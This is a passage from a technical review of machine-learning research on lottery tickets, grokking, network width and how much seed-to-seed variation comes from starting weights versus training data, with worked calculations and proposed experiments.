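Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* that a ticket relearns the solution it came from. The mask and the original weights together put the thinned network close to the pruned version of the trained network, and training leads it back there. If grokked tickets work the same way, a ticket would skip the delay because its mask places it near a solution that the full network reaches only much later. Its speed would then be weak evidence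 of what the full network would have done.

One could test this on modular addition by comparing the frequencies that networks learn. If a ticket always ends with the frequencies of the network that supplied its mask, but a dense network with the same starting weights and a different training set ends with different ones, the mask would predict the final frequencies better than the starting weights do.

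### Moving a mask to another network

Masks usually transfer badly between seeds, but this can happen simply because neurons with the same role are at different positions. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes, so no role is tied to a particular position. The neuron that carries frequency 14 may be at one position in one network and a different position in another, and a mask that refers to neurons by position will then remove the wrong connections.

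*Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (2025), by Adnan, Jain and colleagues, corrects for this in image classifiers. They train two dense networks from different starting weights, match the neurons of one to those of the other, and reorder the first network's mask to fit the second. The reordered mask trains better from the second network's starting weights than the original mask does. Once the neurons are matched, much of what a mask contains apparently does not depend on one particular draw of the weights.

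With this procedure, the mask still depends on the second network, since the researchers have to train that network to find the matching neurons. For modular addition, the matching would also need an extra step, because two seeds often end with different frequencies and a neuron for frequency 14 may have no counterpart in the second network. Multiplying every number by a constant turns one frequency into another, so an experimenter could relabel the numbers this way to line up at least one frequency before reordering the neurons.

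*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) gives similar evidence for networks whose weights are probability distributions instead of single numbers. It reports that in some architectures, tickets with fresh starting weights match the winning ones. So the importance of the original values depends on the kind of network.

### A task in which the parts are visible

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, chose a task where they could say exactly what a good mask preserves, which nobody can do for an image classifier. The inputs are true-or-false variables, and the correct answer is "true" if, in at least one of certain groups of four, all four variables are true.

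A single layer of neurons can solve this with simple patterns of signs in its weights. Neurons that push the output toward "true" have positive weights on all four variables of a group, while those that push it away from "true" have one positive weight and three negative ones. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns codes. Each pairing of a neuron with a group is a site where a code may form, and one neuron can have codes for several groups.

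They count how many of the four weights at a site would have to change for it to match a code. For example, if a neuron that pushes the output toward "true" has weights of 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 on a group, that site needs one change. They call a site near if it needs at most one change. Four random signs are within one change of all-positive in 5 cases out of 16, so near sites aren't rare. They also require each weight to reach a minimum size, which makes accidental matches less common.

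Another layer mixes the variables before they reach the neuron, so a neuron's effective weight on one variable is a weighted sum of many of its actual weights. Pruning some of those actual weights therefore changes all of its effective weights. Suppose a neuron has actual weights of 0.3 and −0.5, and its effective weights on two variables are their sum, −0.2, and the first minus the second, 0.8. If a mask removes the −0.5, both effective weights become 0.3, so pruning has given them matching signs that they didn't have in the starting network.

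Applying a pruning mask to the starting weights can have a large effect. In one run, Bebchuk and Shavit trained the full network to 97.8% accuracy, then kept the largest quarter of its trained first-layer weights and reset them to their starting values. Before any further training, the pruned network had many more codes than the full network had at the start, and it had 85.6% accuracy. Further training raised its accuracy to 96.3%.

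### How much of the ticket was there before the mask?

To measure how close the starting state is to the final one, Bebchuk and Shavit trained a network with 32 neurons and chose a mask that removed half of its first-layer weights. They scored each weight by how much the error would rise without it. Then they looked at the sites where the full network had ended up with a code, and checked how many of these were near at the start of training:

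| Starting state | Share of the full network's final code sites that are near |
|---|---|
| All starting weights, no mask | 59.4% |
| Starting weights with a random mask | 45.6% |
| Starting weights with the ticket's mask | 66.6% |
| Weights from epoch 10 with the ticket's mask | 76.7% |

The paper stresses the 21-percentage-point gap between the ticket and the random mask, but the row without a mask matters more here because it shows an advantage already present in the starting weights. Before pruning, 59.4% of the future code sites are near, compared with 38.9% of all sites. A site that is near at the start is therefore about one and a half times as likely as an average site to end with a code.

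The ticket's mask raises the share by only 7 points, while a random mask lowers it by 14, so about two thirds of the gap between them comes from the damage that random pruning does. Near sites are about equally common overall under the two masks (37.1% of all sites under the ticket's and 37.0% under the random one), but the ticket's mask keeps sites near in the places where the full network later used them. The last row adds another 10 points, but the full network has already been training by epoch 10, so that gain can't be due to the starting weights alone.

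Nearness at the start also doesn't fully determine where codes form. Many near sites did not develop codes, mostly those on neurons where several other codes were forming, while some sites that had looked unpromising did. In the run described above, one code moved to a different neuron during the ticket's training, apparently because its first neuron was crowded. Even with the same starting weights, the ticket reproduced only 53% of the full network's codes on the same neurons, compared with 20% for a network with a random mask.

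The ticket still reached the full network's accuracy, at about 77% compared with 74% for the random mask. The set of codes therefore seems to carry over from one training run to the next more than the exact neurons that hold them.

Bebchuk and Shavit also ran the fresh-weights test. A mask taken from a trained network did best with that network's own starting weights and lost part of its advantage with new ones. Methods that choose a mask based on the new weights then became more competitive. They conclude that a ticket is a mask together with the state it creates.

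This is the clearest evidence that a ticket can depend on something in the starting weights, but it comes from a very small network on a task with no grokking delay. The measure also requires knowing the codes in advance. In modular addition, the nearest equivalent would be the size and phase of each frequency in each neuron. An experimenter could compute these for the starting weights, before and after applying a mask from a grokked network, to separate the advantage already there from what the mask adds.

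### The small circuit forms during the delay

A grokked network often relies on only some of its neurons, and these might seem to be the ticket that was present at the start. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) tracked how this subset forms in networks trained on 60% of the pairs modulo 31, using every training pair at each step. The networks have two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the measurements are from the first.

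They use the size of each neuron's outgoing weights to measure how evenly a layer's neurons contribute. The effective number of neurons is the square of the sum of these sizes, divided by the sum of their squares. Four neurons of size 1 each count as four, while four with sizes 2, 1, 1 and 0 count as 16/6, or about 2.7. Dividing the effective number by the actual number gives the participation, which is 1 when all neurons have outgoing weights of equal size.

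When the networks had just fitted their training pairs, participation was 0.997. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, it had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 across the five seeds, and it hardly changed after that. So almost all of the concentration happened during the delay. Minegishi and colleagues treated their network as a graph and found a similar change. As test accuracy rose, the average path between two neurons grew longer, which they read as a sign of sparser connections.

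In ordinary training, some neurons receive much larger gradients than others. Sager and colleagues then rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights so that all these gradients had the same size, without changing their directions. They kept the starting weights and training pairs the same. The effective number of neurons rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256, while test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. Networks trained either way still solved the task with waves.

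Outgoing weights can be a misleading measure of a neuron's contribution, because a neuron with small outgoing weights can still contribute a lot if its activity is large. So the researchers also removed each neuron in turn and measured how much the correct answer's score changed. By this measure, participation rose from 0.42 to 0.80. The contributions did spread out, though less completely than indicated by the weights.

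### Why some neurons drop out

In these experiments, weight decay is added to each neuron's gradient before the optimizer, Adam, computes the update. Adam largely ignores the overall size of this sum, so the update depends mainly on how large the gradient is relative to the decay term. Neurons with small gradients therefore shrink.

To test this, Sager and colleagues left the gradients unchanged and rescaled only each neuron's weight decay. Participation rose from 0.61 to 0.99, as it had with equal gradients. When they equalized the gradients but also adjusted the decay to preserve each neuron's original ratio between the two, participation stayed at 0.57. Their explanation depends on weight decay entering through the gradient, as it does in their main setup. In a transformer trained with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately, participation was already 0.91 when the normalization parameters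 had no decay.

The concentration is also reversible. When the researchers let an ordinary network grok and then switched to equal gradients, participation rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 epochs, and test accuracy stayed above 98%. Neurons that had almost dropped out of the computation came back into it, so the starting weights had not made them permanently useless.

The size of the subnetwork that pruning finds depends partly on the training method. Sager and colleagues started with 2,048 neurons per layer and removed neurons one at a time for as long as test accuracy stayed at 95%. Ordinary networks were left with between 33 and 98 neurons, and networks trained with equal gradients were left with between 138 and 229. Finding a small subnetwork therefore doesn't show that a small circuit was present in the starting weights.

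### Do the starting weights still choose the survivors?

The learning rule controls how many neurons remain in use, but it applies to every neuron in the same way. A particular training set may favour one frequency over another, but it can't favour a neuron because of its position in the layer. Two neurons that started with exactly the same incoming and outgoing weights would receive the same gradients and remain identical throughout training. If every step uses all the training pairs and there is no dropout, only differences in the starting weights can make neurons develop differently, apart from rounding errors.

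In that sense, the starting weights must determine which neurons survive. But this follows from symmetry and would be true even if nobody could predict the survivors from the weights. The causal reading also requires a property that one can measure at the start and that distinguishes the neurons that later survive.

Such a property could exist. A participation of 0.997 still allows the outgoing sizes to vary by about 5.5% around their mean. By the time of generalization, the variation is between 70% and 83%. In a simplified linear model, Sager and colleagues prove that ordinary training makes each unit grow in proportion to its size, so early relative differences persist, while equal gradients make them fade. For example, two units that start at 1.0 and 1.1 would grow to 10 and 11 in the first case, and to 10 and 10.1 in the second. If a difference persists, weight decay could then eliminate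 one neuron but not the other. However, the model leaves out how weight decay interacts with Adam, and size may not be the property that matters. The equations of He and colleagues suggest that a neuron's phases would also have an effect.

One way to test this is to rank the neurons before training, by weight size and phase misalignment, and compare the ranking with the neurons that survive pruning. Repeating the run with the same starting weights but different training pairs would show how much survival depends on the data. If mostly the same neurons survive every time, the starting weights determine which ones survive, and a mask from one run should work in the others. If the survivors change, the starting weights only determine which neurons could survive, and the training data affects which of them do.

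Even perfectly predicting what survives pruning might not explain when a network groks. In Minegishi and colleagues' test with dead neurons, knowing which neurons to drop did not shorten the delay before grokking.

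## Does width make grokking reliable?

If a network needs neurons that happen to start with favourable weights, a wider layer should help, because each extra neuron is another chance to get one. Suppose each neuron independently has probability q of starting with favourable weights. The probability that none of n neurons does is (1 − q)^n, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q = 0.01, this is 10% for 10 neurons, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300.

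If one lucky neuron is enough for a network to generalize, this probability is also the grok-rate. For any small q, raising the grok-rate from 5% to 95% takes about 58 times as many neurons, so the formula predicts a gradual rise with width. Minegishi and colleagues' edge-popup search failed to find a good selection of connections in the starting weights of their narrower networks, which fits the general idea.

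The formula assumes each neuron's luck is independent of the others'. Programs normally draw the starting weights independently, but all the neurons learn from the same training set. If half of all training sets gave q = 0.02 and the other half gave q = 0, the average would still be 0.01, but even a very wide layer would succeed in at most half of its runs. The formula also fails if success takes more than one lucky neuron. With q = 0.01, a layer of 300 neurons has only an 18% chance of containing at least five. Finally, q may change with width, because wider layers usually start with smaller weights and can learn faster at the same learning rate.

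### Parity with unlimited data

The clearest tests use sparse parity, the task in which Merrill and colleagues traced the winning neurons, where k of the n values in each string determine the answer. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues mostly trained networks on fresh random strings at every step. These networks can't grok because they have no fixed training set to memorize, but in most of them accuracy still stays near chance for a long time and then rises quickly. All 15 main network designs solved parities of two to four values in strings of up to 30, meaning that at least 20% of each design's 25 runs reached full accuracy within 100,000 steps at one of the learning rates tried.

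The networks make progress during the plateau because the gradient is larger for the relevant positions from the start. For example, if a neuron's starting weights are all 1 and two of five positions are relevant, the gradient averaged over all possible strings has size 0.19 for each relevant weight and 0.06, in the opposite direction, for each irrelevant one. The difference is much smaller in longer strings, so the network needs more examples to detect it, roughly n^(k−1) for k relevant positions in a string of length n.

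This differs from a random search for a lucky neuron. None of a million runs finished much sooner than the median, whereas a random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately. For a parity of three values among 40, the time to learn also levelled off as width increased, but a random search should speed up in proportion to the number of neurons.

The starting weights can affect when a network learns even if extra width does little more to speed up learning. Barak and colleagues found similar learning times when they trained repeatedly from the same starting weights on different examples, but quite different times when they changed the starting weights.

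They also prove that a network can learn the task with a width that depends on k and the desired error but not on n. The proof requires an even k, starting weights of 1 and −1, and batches of at least about n^k examples. With that much data, longer strings don't require more neurons.

### When data is scarce

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studied the same task with fixed training sets, which networks can memorize. It covered strings of 50 to 300 values, parities of three or four values, training sets of 100 to a million examples, and widths of 10 to 100,000 neurons. Each combination had 50 runs, and a run counted as a success if its test error fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps.

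At some training set sizes, the success rate rose from 0% in narrow networks to 100% in wide ones. Wider networks did at least as well as narrower ones, with small exceptions. One was a drop from 98% to 96%, which could easily be chance in 50 runs. Wider networks also needed fewer steps. Some of the runs grokked, especially when the training set was barely large enough.

Width probably matters more here because limited data makes the small push towards the relevant positions hard to distinguish from noise. An ordinary neuron can eventually learn those positions with unlimited data, but perhaps only neurons with unusually favourable starting weights can do so with a small training set.

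Wide networks' starting features can't explain their advantage. A network that kept its starting features would need at least a constant multiple of n^k examples at any width, and wide networks succeeded with far fewer.

However, more data sometimes lowered the success rate. As the training set grew, some networks began to succeed, then failed, and then succeeded again when the set was much larger. A simple lottery doesn't predict this, since extra examples shouldn't make a neuron's starting weights less favorable. The training set sizes at which this happened depended on the weight decay, so the course of training also matters. The effect disappeared in wider networks.

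### What the theorems guarantee

To prove that width can make up for scarce data, Edelman and colleagues use an unusual start. Each neuron begins with a weight of 1 on s randomly chosen positions and 0 on all the others. A neuron is lucky if its s positions include all k relevant ones. It then has fewer positions to tell apart, so the number of examples it needs grows with s^(k−1) instead of n^(k−1). With 40 positions, three of them relevant, the numbers are:

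| Starting connections per neuron | Chance that a neuron is lucky | Neurons for a 95% chance of at least one lucky neuron | Relative number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.5% | 25 | 16 |
| 10 | 1.2% | 246 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2,959 | 1 |

Fewer starting connections make lucky neurons rarer but let them learn from less data. For even k, Edelman and colleagues prove that, up to constants that depend on k, (n/s)^k neurons and (s/k)^(k−1) n² log n examples are enough to learn the task with 99% probability. The proof uses learning rates and weight decay set separately for each layer and step.

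A second theorem covers neurons that start with fewer connections than there are relevant positions. Such a neuron is lucky if all its connections go to relevant positions, because it then has fewer of them left to find. This theorem guarantees less than the first. It shows that after one training step the network contains a subnetwork that approximately computes the parity, but not that further training will make the full network use it.

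Neither theorem covers ordinary starting weights, where every neuron is connected to every position and luck is a matter of degree. The experiments included networks that started this way, and width helped them too.

Edelman and colleagues also prove a limit on learning with noisy gradients. The product of the numbers of weights, steps and examples must be at least roughly the number of possible sets of positions times the desired success rate. This limit is too loose to predict which networks failed. The largest task in their experiments has 331 million possible sets. Even a 10-neuron network for that task has about 3,000 weights, and multiplying these by 100,000 steps gives 300 million before counting the examples.

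A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence of lucky neurons. Edelman and colleagues trained 100 neurons, each with two starting connections, on the parity of five values among 50. They kept the five neurons with the largest final weights, reset them to their starting weights and retrained them with various seeds. These five neurons learned quickly, while the large majority of five-neuron networks with new starting weights did not. Minegishi and colleagues didn't report this comparison with new starting weights for grokked tickets.

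So the original weights gave an advantage that persisted when the training examples changed. But only 0.8% of neurons, or about one in a network of 100, start with both connections on relevant positions, so most of the five survivors probably had some weaker advantage. These networks also trained on fresh examples at every step, so the test shows that lucky neurons can learn faster, but not that they end a grokking delay.

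### When width cancels the lottery

In modular addition, width can also make the luck of the starting weights irrelevant. In the 512-neuron network that He and colleagues trained modulo 23, 11 frequencies competed within each neuron, and the neuron's starting weights influenced which one won. If each neuron's frequency were instead drawn independently, with all 11 equally likely, n neurons would all miss a given frequency with probability (10/11)^n. The layer would then miss 11 × (10/11)^n frequencies on average, which is almost zero for 512 neurons.

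A layer with 20 neurons misses 1.6 of the 11 frequencies on average and covers all of them only 11% of the time. With 512 neurons, the average number missed is about 7 × 10⁻²¹, so the layer almost certainly covers them all. The wide layer's neurons are also spread more evenly across the frequencies. Each frequency has 46.5 neurons on average, with a standard deviation of 14% of that average, compared with 1.8 neurons and 71% in the narrow layer.

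Width also helps with phases. He et al. found that neurons with the same frequency have phases spread almost evenly around the circle, which lets the errors in their contributions cancel. Even if the phases were random, they would balance better with more neurons. If each phase is drawn as an arrow of length 1, the average of the arrows would typically have a length of 0.71 for two neurons and 0.15 for 46.

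A new seed might therefore change the frequency of almost every neuron but hardly affect whether or when the network as a whole generalizes.

This cancellation requires most frequencies to survive somewhere in the network. With weight decay, Nanda and colleagues' main transformer and Ding and colleagues' networks kept no more than five frequencies. In these networks, the frequencies compete in an embedding that all the neurons share, so adding neurons doesn't simply add independent draws. A wide layer may also leave most of its neurons unused, as when Sager and colleagues pruned layers of 2,048 neurons to fewer than 100.

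Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found similar concentration in transformers trained on modular division. If the nonzero numbers are written as powers of a suitable number, division subtracts exponents, so waves over the exponents can play the role that waves over the numbers play in addition. In ten trained networks, between four and nine frequencies dominated the output weights. Removing these frequencies cut median accuracy from 99.5% to 53.4%, while removing the others left it at 94.0%.

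The few frequencies that survive can still vary with the seed, and they can affect the whole network, for example by making its solution more or less efficient. In Song and Ye's networks, the frequencies that survived started with about a 6% advantage in their share of the embedding's strength. This advantage is evidence of a bias in the starting weights, but it is too small to show that those weights alone determine which frequencies survive.

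### Larger models and the delay

Song and Ye's main experiment measured how model size affects the delay. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the division questions for each of the ten primes from 97 to 139. They varied the embedding width, the number of values that represent each symbol, from 20 to 1,000. For the prime 113, the networks ranged from about 17,500 weights to 32 million. They ran each combination of prime and width with ten seeds, which also changed the data split, for up to 5,000 epochs.

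The smallest networks learned neither the training nor the test questions. Somewhat larger ones generalized without a delay, and still larger ones memorized the training questions before generalizing. Some networks generalized immediately even though their estimated storage capacity was more than memorizing required, so a lack of capacity doesn't fully explain why smaller networks didn't memorize first.

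Song and Ye explain the pattern with two times that both fall as networks grow. One is the time to generalize on division. The other is the time to memorize random answers that contain about as much information as the division training set. Memorizing speeds up more steeply with size. For p = 113, their fitted formulas give:

| Number of weights | Epochs to memorize random answers | Epochs to generalize |
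|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 210 | 125 |
| 400,000 | 25 | 58 |

The smaller network would generalize before it could memorize, and the larger one would memorize first. The second row uses the memorization formula outside the range it was fitted to, but the measured times also cross.

Song and Ye define the onset of grokking as the smallest model size at which all ten seeds show a delay. Across the ten primes, the onset and the crossing point rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but the onset typically came at a size 32% below the crossing point. The comparison is partly circular, because the delay and the generalization time both come from the same record of test accuracy.

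The delay becomes consistent at this onset, but networks do not begin to generalize more reliably there. Even a one-epoch delay counts, and many of the shortest delays near the onset lasted only a few epochs. In one run modulo 113 with an embedding width of 128, training accuracy reached 99% at epoch 55 and test accuracy at epoch 95, a much shorter delay than in the best-known grokking experiments.

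Song and Ye predicted from their formulas that no model would show a consistent delay for primes above about 168. None of the model sizes they tried had a delay in all ten seeds at 193, 197 or 199, but five did at 173, 181 and 191. The result also depends on requiring a delay in all ten seeds, since eight of the ten had a delay of one or two epochs at p = 197 and embedding width 316.

### Whether, when and how consistently

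Width affects the grok-rate most clearly in parity with limited data. In modular division, there was little room for improvement. All but 370 of Song and Ye's 17,360 runs, including those with the larger primes, reached 98% test accuracy within the training budget. Of those 370, 369 had not fitted their training questions either, so almost every network that memorized also generalized.

Width had a larger effect on timing. In the fitted formula for division, doubling the number of weights cuts the time to generalize by slightly more than half. Larger networks generalize in fewer epochs but later relative to memorization.

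These averages leave out runs that never reached 99% accuracy. The fits excluded 212 of 3,270 generalization runs and 966 of 1,640 memorization runs. If most of the excluded runs came from small networks, the formulas underestimate how long those networks take and how much extra size helps.

How width affects the spread between seeds is less clear. Song and Ye focus on the shortest delay and the average times, which don't measure how much seeds vary. Some very wide networks still varied considerably. With p = 149 and an embedding width of 1,000, the delay averaged 36.4 epochs over five seeds, but at least one seed had no delay, so the standard deviation must be at least half the mean. Width may average out differences between individual neurons, but the network as a whole can still behave differently from seed to seed.

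### More tickets or faster learning?

Widening the network in these experiments also changes the effect of each training step. Edelman and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 at every width, and Song and Ye used 0.001. If each output weight moves equally far, a layer with ten times as many neurons can change the network's output about ten times as much in one step. Standard starting weights also shrink as layers widen. Quadrupling a layer's width halves the usual size of the weights in the next layer, so an update of the same size changes them by a larger fraction.

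Song and Ye's tests with random answers suggest how much this might matter. For p = 113, the average numbers of epochs to memorize, with two seeds per setting, were:

| Learning rate | Embedding width 64 | Embedding width 216 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,507 | 120.5 |
| 0.0003 | 558 | 42 |
| 0.001 | 814 | 17 |

At the same learning rate, the wider network memorized between 12.5 and 48 times as fast. A fairer comparison lowers the learning rate roughly in proportion to width. Width 216 at 0.0001 was still 4.6 times as fast as width 64 at 0.0003, and width 216 at 0.0003 was 19 times as fast as width 64 at 0.001. Learning speed may explain part of the advantage, though probably not all of it. But these results concern memorization rather than grokking, and two seeds are too few to measure the remaining advantage precisely.

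Width can also act like a larger initialization scale. When many neurons contribute to the output, each needs to change less to fit the training data, so training can become lazier. This might explain why larger networks memorize before they generalize, but not why they succeed at parity with little data, since lazy training does badly there. Song and Ye changed the initialization scale directly, but could locate both the onset and the crossing in only five of 15 cases, too few to settle the question.

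A better test would change the number of tickets without changing the width. One could build a 1,000-neuron network from ten copies each of 100 neurons. Without dropout, the copies would stay identical, so the network would have only 100 distinct tickets. One could then compare it with a network of 1,000 independently drawn neurons, after matching the size of their starting outputs and how fast they fit the training set. If both generalized equally often, the benefit of width would not come from the extra tickets.

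Sparse parity allows an even more direct test because an experimenter can identify lucky neurons before training. Using Edelman and colleagues' sparse starts, they could draw 10,000 neurons and replace every lucky one with an unlucky one, keeping the width, initialization scale and learning rate the same. If wide networks succeed because they contain lucky neurons, their success rate should fall sharply after the replacement.

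## How much of the spread between seeds comes from the starting weights?

When two runs with different seeds grok at different times, the cause may be their starting weights, training pairs, batch order or rounding errors. It may also be a combination of these, because starting weights that suit one training set may not suit another. An experimenter has to vary the sources both separately and together to find out how much each contributes.

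### Crossing starting weights with training sets

In a crossed design, the experimenter draws several sets of starting weights and several data splits, then trains a network for every combination. This table shows invented results for three of each, with grokking times in thousands of steps:

| Starting weights | Split X | Split Y | Split Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
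| B | 6 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| C | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Average | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

The main effect of the starting weights is the difference between the row averages, which run from 8 to 12. The main effect of the data split is smaller, since the column averages run only from 9 to 11. If these two effects simply added, weights A would take 7 on split X, which is the overall average of 10, minus 2 for the weights and 1 for the split. They take 10, and the extra 3 is the interaction between these weights and this split. If we treat the nine runs as the whole population, their variance is 7.3. The main effect of the starting weights accounts for 36% of it, the main effect of the split for 9%, and the interaction for 55%.

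If some starting weights are simply better than others, as the lottery-ticket view holds, the main effect of the weights should be large. A large interaction between the weights and the training split would be hard to reconcile with that view. Weights B are the fastest of the three on split X and the slowest on split Y, so it makes little sense to call them lucky or unlucky without naming the training set.

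An experimenter who used only one split couldn't separate the effect of the starting weights from their interaction with the split. With the split fixed, the variance between starting weights averages 6.7, or 91% of the total, because it includes the interaction. With the starting weights fixed, the variance between splits averages 64% of the total for the same reason. *What causes the test error?* (2020) describes a similar problem in the theory of test error. Dividing the variance in one order made the training samples seem to dominate, while swapping the order made initialization seem to dominate.

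Grokking times are best converted to logarithms before this analysis. If one set of weights makes every run take 20% longer to grok, it adds the same amount to every logarithm. In raw steps, it adds more to slow runs than to fast ones, so the effect looks like an interaction. Runs that never grok have no grokking time, so the share of runs that grok needs a separate comparison.

The experimenter also has to repeat each combination, because otherwise noise can't be separated from interaction. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained to act in small grid worlds, uses a model with all four parts: a main effect for the training seed, a main effect for the map, their interaction, and noise from testing the same agent on the same map again. In a grokking study, the repeats could use different batch orders. If every step uses the whole training set, there is no batch order to vary,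 but the repeats could use different numbers of processor threads, which changes only the rounding. A real study would need far more than three rows and columns, because with so few, interaction alone can make the averages differ.

### When the sources overlap

Even without a full crossing, one can estimate the interaction from three variances: one when only the first source changes, one when only the second changes, and one when both change. The first two each include the interaction, so their sum counts it twice. Subtracting the third variance from that sum leaves the interaction plus any noise.

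*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, for a language model with 300 million weights, the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both initialization and data order varied, 0.0076 when only initialization varied, and 0.0072 when only data order varied. Squaring these and applying the rule assigns about 63% of the variance to interaction and noise, 23% to initialization and 14% to data order. These shares are rough because each standard deviation comes from only five models.

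Varying only the starting weights can produce almost as much spread as varying the data order and image distortions too. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, varying only the starting weights gave 26% less variance than varying all three when training lasted four epochs, but almost no less when it lasted 64. Across 4,000 of these longer runs, the standard deviation in test accuracy was 0.158% when only the starting weights varied and 0.160% when all three did.

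*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports one of the few fully crossed experiments, which combined every set of starting weights for a pretrained model's new final layer with every data order. Holding either one fixed reduced the standard deviation only slightly. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), initialization and data order affected accuracy about equally on inputs unlike the training data, but hardly affected it on familiar inputs.

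A simple explanation is that training magnifies small differences, so changing any one source of randomness is enough to produce a nearly unrelated outcome. Ootani cites Summers and Dinneen's *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* as showing that seeds, GPU software and the order of summation all produce statistically indistinguishable amounts of variation. When training behaves this way, the starting weights can have a large effect with everything else fixed, even if no set of starting weights is consistently good or bad.

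*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends randomizing as many sources of variation as possible, including the data split. This gives a better estimate of average performance, but an experimenter then can't attribute the spread to any one source.

### What grokking experiments have varied

No grokking study appears to have crossed starting weights with data splits. The closest experiments fix one and vary the other.

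In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained 1,000 networks from different starting weights on the same training set. Each network had to tell whether two numbers from 0 to 47 had the same parity. Every training step used all 267 distinct pairs in the training set. After 10,000 epochs, 177 of the 1,000 networks had a test accuracy of at least 95%.

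Apart from rounding errors, only the starting weights can explain why those 177 succeeded and the others did not. This is strong evidence that starting weights can affect whether a network groks within a fixed budget. But every run used the same training set. The successful weights might do no better than the others on another training set, which would mean the effect is an interaction between weights and data. Lin and Wang could have tested for this with about as many runs by crossing 30 sets of starting weights with 30 training sets.

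The effect also depends on the task. Lin and Wang trained networks on addition modulo 67, using a fixed quarter of the pairs and counting 5 + 4 and 4 + 5 as one pair. All 16 sets of starting weights they tried led to clear grokking.

Barak and colleagues came closer to showing a main effect of the starting weights. Learning times in their parity experiments depended more on those weights than on the examples, but their networks had no fixed training set to memorize. Liu and colleagues found that some seeds were consistently slow, which also suggests a stable cause, though that cause could be the training pairs.

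Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks from each of ten embeddings, redrawing the later layers' weights and the training data together for every network. From their survival rates, we can therefore estimate the main effect of only one part of the starting weights, the embedding.

Suppose that a frequency survived in 30 of the 50 networks with the same embedding. Either unfavourable training sets or unfavourable weights in the later layers could have caused all 20 failures. If the weights caused them, the starting weights as a whole would control survival much more tightly than the embedding alone does. Either source could also have mattered only in combination with that embedding. The design averages over both sources, so it can show that the embedding matters but not how much of the remaining spread comes from the other starting weights.

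Ding and colleagues could have separated the effects of the later weights and the data with the same 500 runs, by crossing ten embeddings with five sets of later weights and ten training sets. Each combination would have had only one run, but they could have averaged the results for each set of later weights and for each training set.

### Outcomes that depend on rounding

In Ootani's experiments, runs with different seeds had very different results even though they all started from the same pretrained weights. On addition modulo 10, transition times ranged from epoch 320 to epoch 760. In the experiment comparing successful and unsuccessful solutions on that task, only five of 42 seeds produced networks that generalized.

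Ootani then tested whether rounding could change the result for a given seed. In the first comparison, Ootani trained networks from 300 seeds, each on one CPU thread and again on four, which changed only the order of summation. The second comparison used stronger weight decay and trained networks from 100 seeds, each on a CPU and again on a GPU. Both comparisons used addition modulo 10 and a success threshold of 70% test accuracy.

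The average grok-rate hardly changed in either comparison, but some individual seeds changed outcome. Between one thread and four, 21 seeds went from success to failure and 28 went from failure to success, so the number of successes rose from 74 to 81. Between the two kinds of processor, 19 seeds changed outcome, and the number of successes went from 86 to 85.

The number of flips is easier to interpret next to the number that chance would produce if the seed had no influence at all. Two unrelated runs with a success rate of about 26% would have different outcomes 38% of the time. The comparison for both experiments is:

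| Change | Success rates | Observed flips | Expected flips if the seed had no influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thread to four | 25% and 27% | 49 of 300 | 115 of 300 |
| Ordinary to graphics processor | 86% and 85% | 19 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

In the first comparison, seeds flipped 43% as often as they would if the runs were unrelated, so the data split and batch order still had a considerable influence. In the second, they flipped 77% as often, so a seed's result on one kind of processor does little to predict its result on the other. Ootani stresses that the share of flipped seeds was similar in the two settings, at 16% and 19%, but the second setting was much less predictable relative to chance.

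The second figure is imprecise, though. With 100 seeds, 19 is not far from 25. The number of flips also varied with the success threshold, from 8 to 23 when Ootani moved it between 60% and 80%. In the first comparison, the number ranged only from 45 to 62 out of 300.

Ootani's experiments are also limited in what they can show about grokking in general. Addition modulo 10 has only 100 possible questions. The tests of weight decay on this task use 80 for training, which leaves 20 for testing, so one answer changes the test accuracy by five percentage points. The networks generalized only shortly after they memorized the training set. The study covers one small architecture and moduli up to 10, and Ootani leaves open whether larger networks are as sensitive. Since every run starts from the same pretrained weights, the results can't show how much variation random starting weights would add.

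Ootani's tests show why a comparison needs many paired seeds. Before these tests, changing the thread count had appeared to lower the grok-rate from 95% to 55%, but the effect disappeared in the larger comparison. The same caution applies to the 177 successes in Lin and Wang's experiment. Rerunning the same 1,000 starting weights with a different thread count would show how many of the 177 succeed again.

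### Why the same effect can look large or negligible

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* attributes only 1–2% of the variance in the logarithm of grokking time to initialization. That percentage depends on how much else the experiment varied.

The study trained perceptrons with two hidden layers under 384 combinations of task, width, training set size, learning rate and weight decay. According to its fitted formula, a network groks about 11 times as fast with the largest training set as with the smallest, and about nine times as fast with the strongest weight decay as with the weakest. Differences between seeds are bound to look small beside these effects.

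Suppose that grokking times in each setting vary by about 20% between seeds, which is a variance of 0.04 in natural logarithms. The share of the total variance that comes from the seeds then depends on which two settings we compare:

| Average times in the two settings | Variance between settings | Variance between seeds | Seeds' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 100,000 steps | 5.30 | 0.04 | 0.7% |
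| 1,000 and 2,000 steps | 0.12 | 0.04 | 25% |
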